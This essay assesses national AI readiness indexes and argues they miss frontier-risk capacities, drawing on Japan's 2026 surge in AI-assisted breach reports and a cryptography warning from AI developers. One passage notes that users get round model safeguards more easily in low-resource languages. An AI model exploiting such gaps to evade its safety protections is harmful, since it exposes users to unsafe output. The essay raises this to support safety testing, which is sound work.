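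No assessment in the table gives even a rough count of the people who can test a model. UNESCO asks for the number of AI researchers at universities and public research organisations, which includes roboticists and AI ethics specialists. Zeng and colleagues count publications on AI safety and security. Either figure could be high in a country whose government has never asked a researcher to test a model.

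The AGILE Index gives governments a reason to do less about incident reporting. Zeng and colleagues treat recorded incidents as a sign of exposure to risk, so more incidents mean a lower score. Incidents are one of two equally weighted dimensions in one of four equally weighted pillars, so they account for 12.5 per cent of the total (1/2 × 1/4). A country whose incident score fell by 30 points out of 100 would lose 3.75 points overall, while setting up its first AI governance body would add at most about 3.6 (100 × 1/7 × 1/4). The incidents come from public databases that rely heavily on news coverage, so a confidential reporting scheme would not lower a country's score, but one that published its findings might.

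Every index whose sources are clear takes its cybersecurity score from elsewhere. UNESCO uses a ranking from Comparitech, a consumer website that reviews security software, and places it under data protection. GIRAI and AGILE both use the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which mostly records measures such as laws, strategies and national response teams. The ITU index determines 1.2 per cent of a country's GIRAI score before any penalty (30% × 1/5 × 1/5). GIRAI's researchers also look for AI-driven cyberattacks, but only those that the government itself carries out.

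Oxford Insights is the only producer whose description is broad enough to include biosecurity and emergencies. Its resilience pillar also covers AI's social, economic and environmental effects, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a government can handle a crisis. Kenya scores 70.7 on resilience and Finland 62.0, although Finland is well known for its emergency stockpiles and civil defence. Kenya may be better prepared for AI's effects on society, but the scores probably rank the two countries in the wrong order for emergency planning.

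Zeng and colleagues deal most directly with contacts between governments. One of their indicators covers nine international agreements and meetings, including the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. If the nine count equally, attending the Network's meeting adds about 0.2 points out of 100. GIRAI has nothing similar. In a table that matches each part of UNESCO's Recommendation to an indicator, Adams and colleagues leave the row for international co-operation blank.

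### Japan's 830 breach reports

Cyberattacks by people using AI rose sharply in autumn 2026. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but we can't tell how many from the count. One attack on a shared supplier can also produce dozens of reports if each of its customers has to file one.

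Japan's government could see the rise in attacks within weeks because Japanese law has required companies to report serious data breaches since April 2022. This duty comes from data protection law and has nothing to do with AI. A country without such a duty might have suffered just as many attacks and recorded none of them.

The regulator and the cyber agency then needed enough people. If one official can deal with one report a day, the regulator needed about 52 officials on the work in October and fewer than seven in the spring. Officials also needed ways to reach other governments and the companies whose models the attackers were using. Attackers used cheap open models as well as illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Contacts at these companies are less useful against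 open models, because a developer can close a stolen account but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Japan's scores were high before the attacks. It ranked 14th in the Oxford Insights index and seventh on resilience, and 24th in GIRAI. It was one of three countries that had taken part in every international agreement and meeting that Zeng and colleagues count, and ITU had placed it in the top tier for cybersecurity in 2024. These results correctly showed that Japan is a well-organised country, but not whether its regulator could cope with nearly eight times as many reports, because the assessments record whether a body exists and not how much work it can handle when reports surge.

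The rise in reports doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, because countries that require reports record more attacks, much as well-prepared countries recorded more COVID-19 deaths. A fair test would compare how quickly companies in different countries discovered and recovered from similar attacks.

The case also exposes a gap in the RAM that has little to do with frontier AI. UNESCO asks 11 follow-up questions about data protection law, on subjects including consent, sensitive data and compensation, but none about whether companies must report a breach.

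### The warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move to those standards earlier than they had intended, in the first half of 2027.

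The companies had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026).

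A government without such contacts learned of the problem when the public did, on a weekend. It then had to decide how much to spend on replacing the encryption in its tax office, hospitals and banks without knowing which algorithms were weak. It needed cryptographers who could judge how seriously to take the announcement, an official who could order the replacement to start early, and a list of the algorithms each public system uses. Incident reporting did not help, because nobody had yet been harmed. A legal power over developers would also have been little use to most states, because the companies and their unreleased models were in the United States.

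The United States ranks first in the Oxford Insights index and Britain third, so in one sense a high score would have identified the governments that were ready. But the United States heard early because the companies are American, and Britain heard because its signals intelligence agencies have worked closely with American ones since the 1940s. Neither reason has much to do with AI readiness. The RAM has no questions about cryptographers, duty officers or lists of algorithms.

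Countries do at least get credit in the AGILE Index for joining the network of AI safety institutes. But the call to Britain went to its cyber agency. Kenya was the network's only member in sub-Saharan Africa when Iida and colleagues wrote, and its membership doesn't show whether its cyber agency would get the same call.

### Whether most states need frontier questions

People who worry mainly about severe risks have good reason to think the assessments measure the wrong things. The assessments almost entirely omit biosecurity and emergency decisions, and the indexes weight the topics they do cover without regard to severity. In GIRAI, the indicator for AI safety and security counts for 3 per cent of the score, the same as the one for impact assessments. Records of past incidents don't correct this, because they mostly describe frequent harms. Zeng and colleagues found that digital security,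 human rights and privacy were the most common subjects, and warn that rarer incidents may point to deeper, longer-term effects.

The assessments are also slow. Zeng and colleagues collected most of their evidence by March 2025, and GIRAI's researchers stopped collecting theirs in September 2025, a year before the rise in attacks. A minister who read both indexes in October 2026 would have been reading mostly about conditions before that rise.

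An index that awards points for adding another AI framework also does nothing to improve testing or auditing once the rules are written. In 2025 the UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 40 experts, to assess the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. The panel published its first findings in its *Preliminary Report* (2026). According to The Next Web (2026), it counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines and found that hardly anyone tests whether they work. Companies still carry out many of the safety assessments of their own products, and poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

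The opposite view rests on the fact that few states host a frontier developer. Zeng and colleagues found that 40 countries had produced 375 large-scale AI systems by March 2025, and that the United States and China accounted for about 60 per cent of AI publications, researchers and large systems developed over the previous year. Oxford Insights' chief executive divides countries into "model makers" and "model takers". A model taker with no AI laboratories gains little from a law on inspecting them. It has more use for courts, a data protection authority, a competent cyber agency and officials who know what software the state runs.

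In its November 2026 brief on capacity-building, the UN panel finds that countries can build AI capacity in several ways and need not develop frontier models, according to the summary on the UN Innovation Network's website, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Whether a country benefits depends partly on computing power, models and the number of people trained, but also on effective institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern AI systems. When the United Nations released the panel's first report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said similarly that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". UN India's *AI explained* also lists technical expertise and institutions among the things countries need to govern AI on their own terms.

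The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reason to apply this to severe risks as well. Safeguards on models will sometimes fail, so societies need to be able to absorb the damage and recover, which depends on measures such as sturdier infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. The attacks of autumn 2026 are consistent with this. Britain's cyber agency judged that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The pandemic studies also supported general competence over specialised plans.

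This is strong support for general institutions but weaker support for the assessments. Japan detected the attacks through a duty to report breaches, and UNESCO doesn't ask whether countries have such a duty. A country could follow every recommendation in a typical readiness report and still have nobody on call at weekends.

Biosecurity is harder for defenders of the assessments, because a data protection authority can't identify a pathogen. They can reply that the Global Health Security Index and WHO's external evaluations already cover laboratories and outbreak response. Cybersecurity also has its own tool, the *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* from GCSCC, a research centre at the University of Oxford. It covers attackers' use of AI, the security of AI systems, and wider dangers such as deepfakes. An AI index that repeated all of this would be long and expensive. But a president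 who quotes a single AI readiness rank is unlikely to look up three other assessments, and none of them would show whether the health ministry has a contact at an AI laboratory.

For the United States and China, the critics are largely right. Other countries depend on those two governments to learn what their developers have found, so if either government has weak powers to obtain that information, every country is affected. The AGILE Index reflected one such weakening only indirectly. The United States fell from first place to second in 2025, mainly because President Trump had revoked an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Zeng and colleagues lowered the country's score for a more lenient approach to AI legislation, but the score doesn't separately measure the government's loss of access to those results.

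For most other states, the general institutions come first, but a few of the six capacities, such as testing in local languages, would cost little to add. The UN panel found that users can get round safety protections more easily in some languages with few digital resources. It also found that test sets developed with native speakers let a country check how systems perform in its own languages. A small team in Nairobi or Dhaka could therefore find dangerous failures that a laboratory in San Francisco would miss. UNESCO already asks about data for training AI systems in local languages, and could also ask whether anyone has tested the systems' safeguards in those languages.

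### Counting AI safety institutes

An assessment producer that wanted to cover frontier AI would probably start by counting AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes are easy to count, and Iida and colleagues report that more countries are setting them up. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* already includes them among its indicators.

Giving a point for having an institute would encourage countries to open one whether or not it improved oversight. Suppose one country opens an institute with four staff, a website and no access to any model before its release. Another has no institute, but 12 people in its cyber agency test models under agreements with two developers. Only the first country would score the point. A minister in the second might reasonably respond by moving the 12 testers into a new institute, which would set their work back several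 months.

The AGILE Index can give a country credit for an AI governance body that does little. It checks whether a country has "established or designated" such a body, so a government could qualify by adding a line to an existing office's job description. Its item on the network of AI safety institutes records who attended one meeting in 2024. A founding member could therefore cut its institute's entire budget and keep the credit, and a country that builds an excellent institute in 2026 couldn't earn it. Assessments can't rely on institutes' names either, because in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and the United States replaced its own with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

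Better indicators would measure what an institute does. Assessment producers could ask how many staff tested a model in the past year, how many models they examined before release, and whether any developer changed a product as a result. Governments can inflate these figures too, for example by counting an afternoon with a public chatbot as a test. But they would have to show some evidence of work, and an outsider could ask to see the test report.

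Much of this information is secret for good reasons. Developers give testers access on condition of confidentiality, and a public list of ministries that still use weak encryption would help attackers. Outside researchers who work from published documents, as GIRAI's do, will never see this information. UNESCO's national teams include officials who might, but UNESCO publishes the finished report online, so the sensitive answers would need to go in a confidential annex.

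An unannounced drill would avoid some of these problems. An assessor could tell a government one Saturday that a widely used AI system had become dangerous, then time how long it took to find the person in charge, warn 50 hospitals and reach the developer. The result could be a single number of hours, which would reveal little sensitive information. A government that practised to improve its time would mostly be improving its ability to respond to a real emergency, although it might only get faster at contacting those 50 hospitals. Scores for exercising response plans did little to predict COVID-19 deaths, but they recorded whether a country had held an exercise, not how well it had performed.
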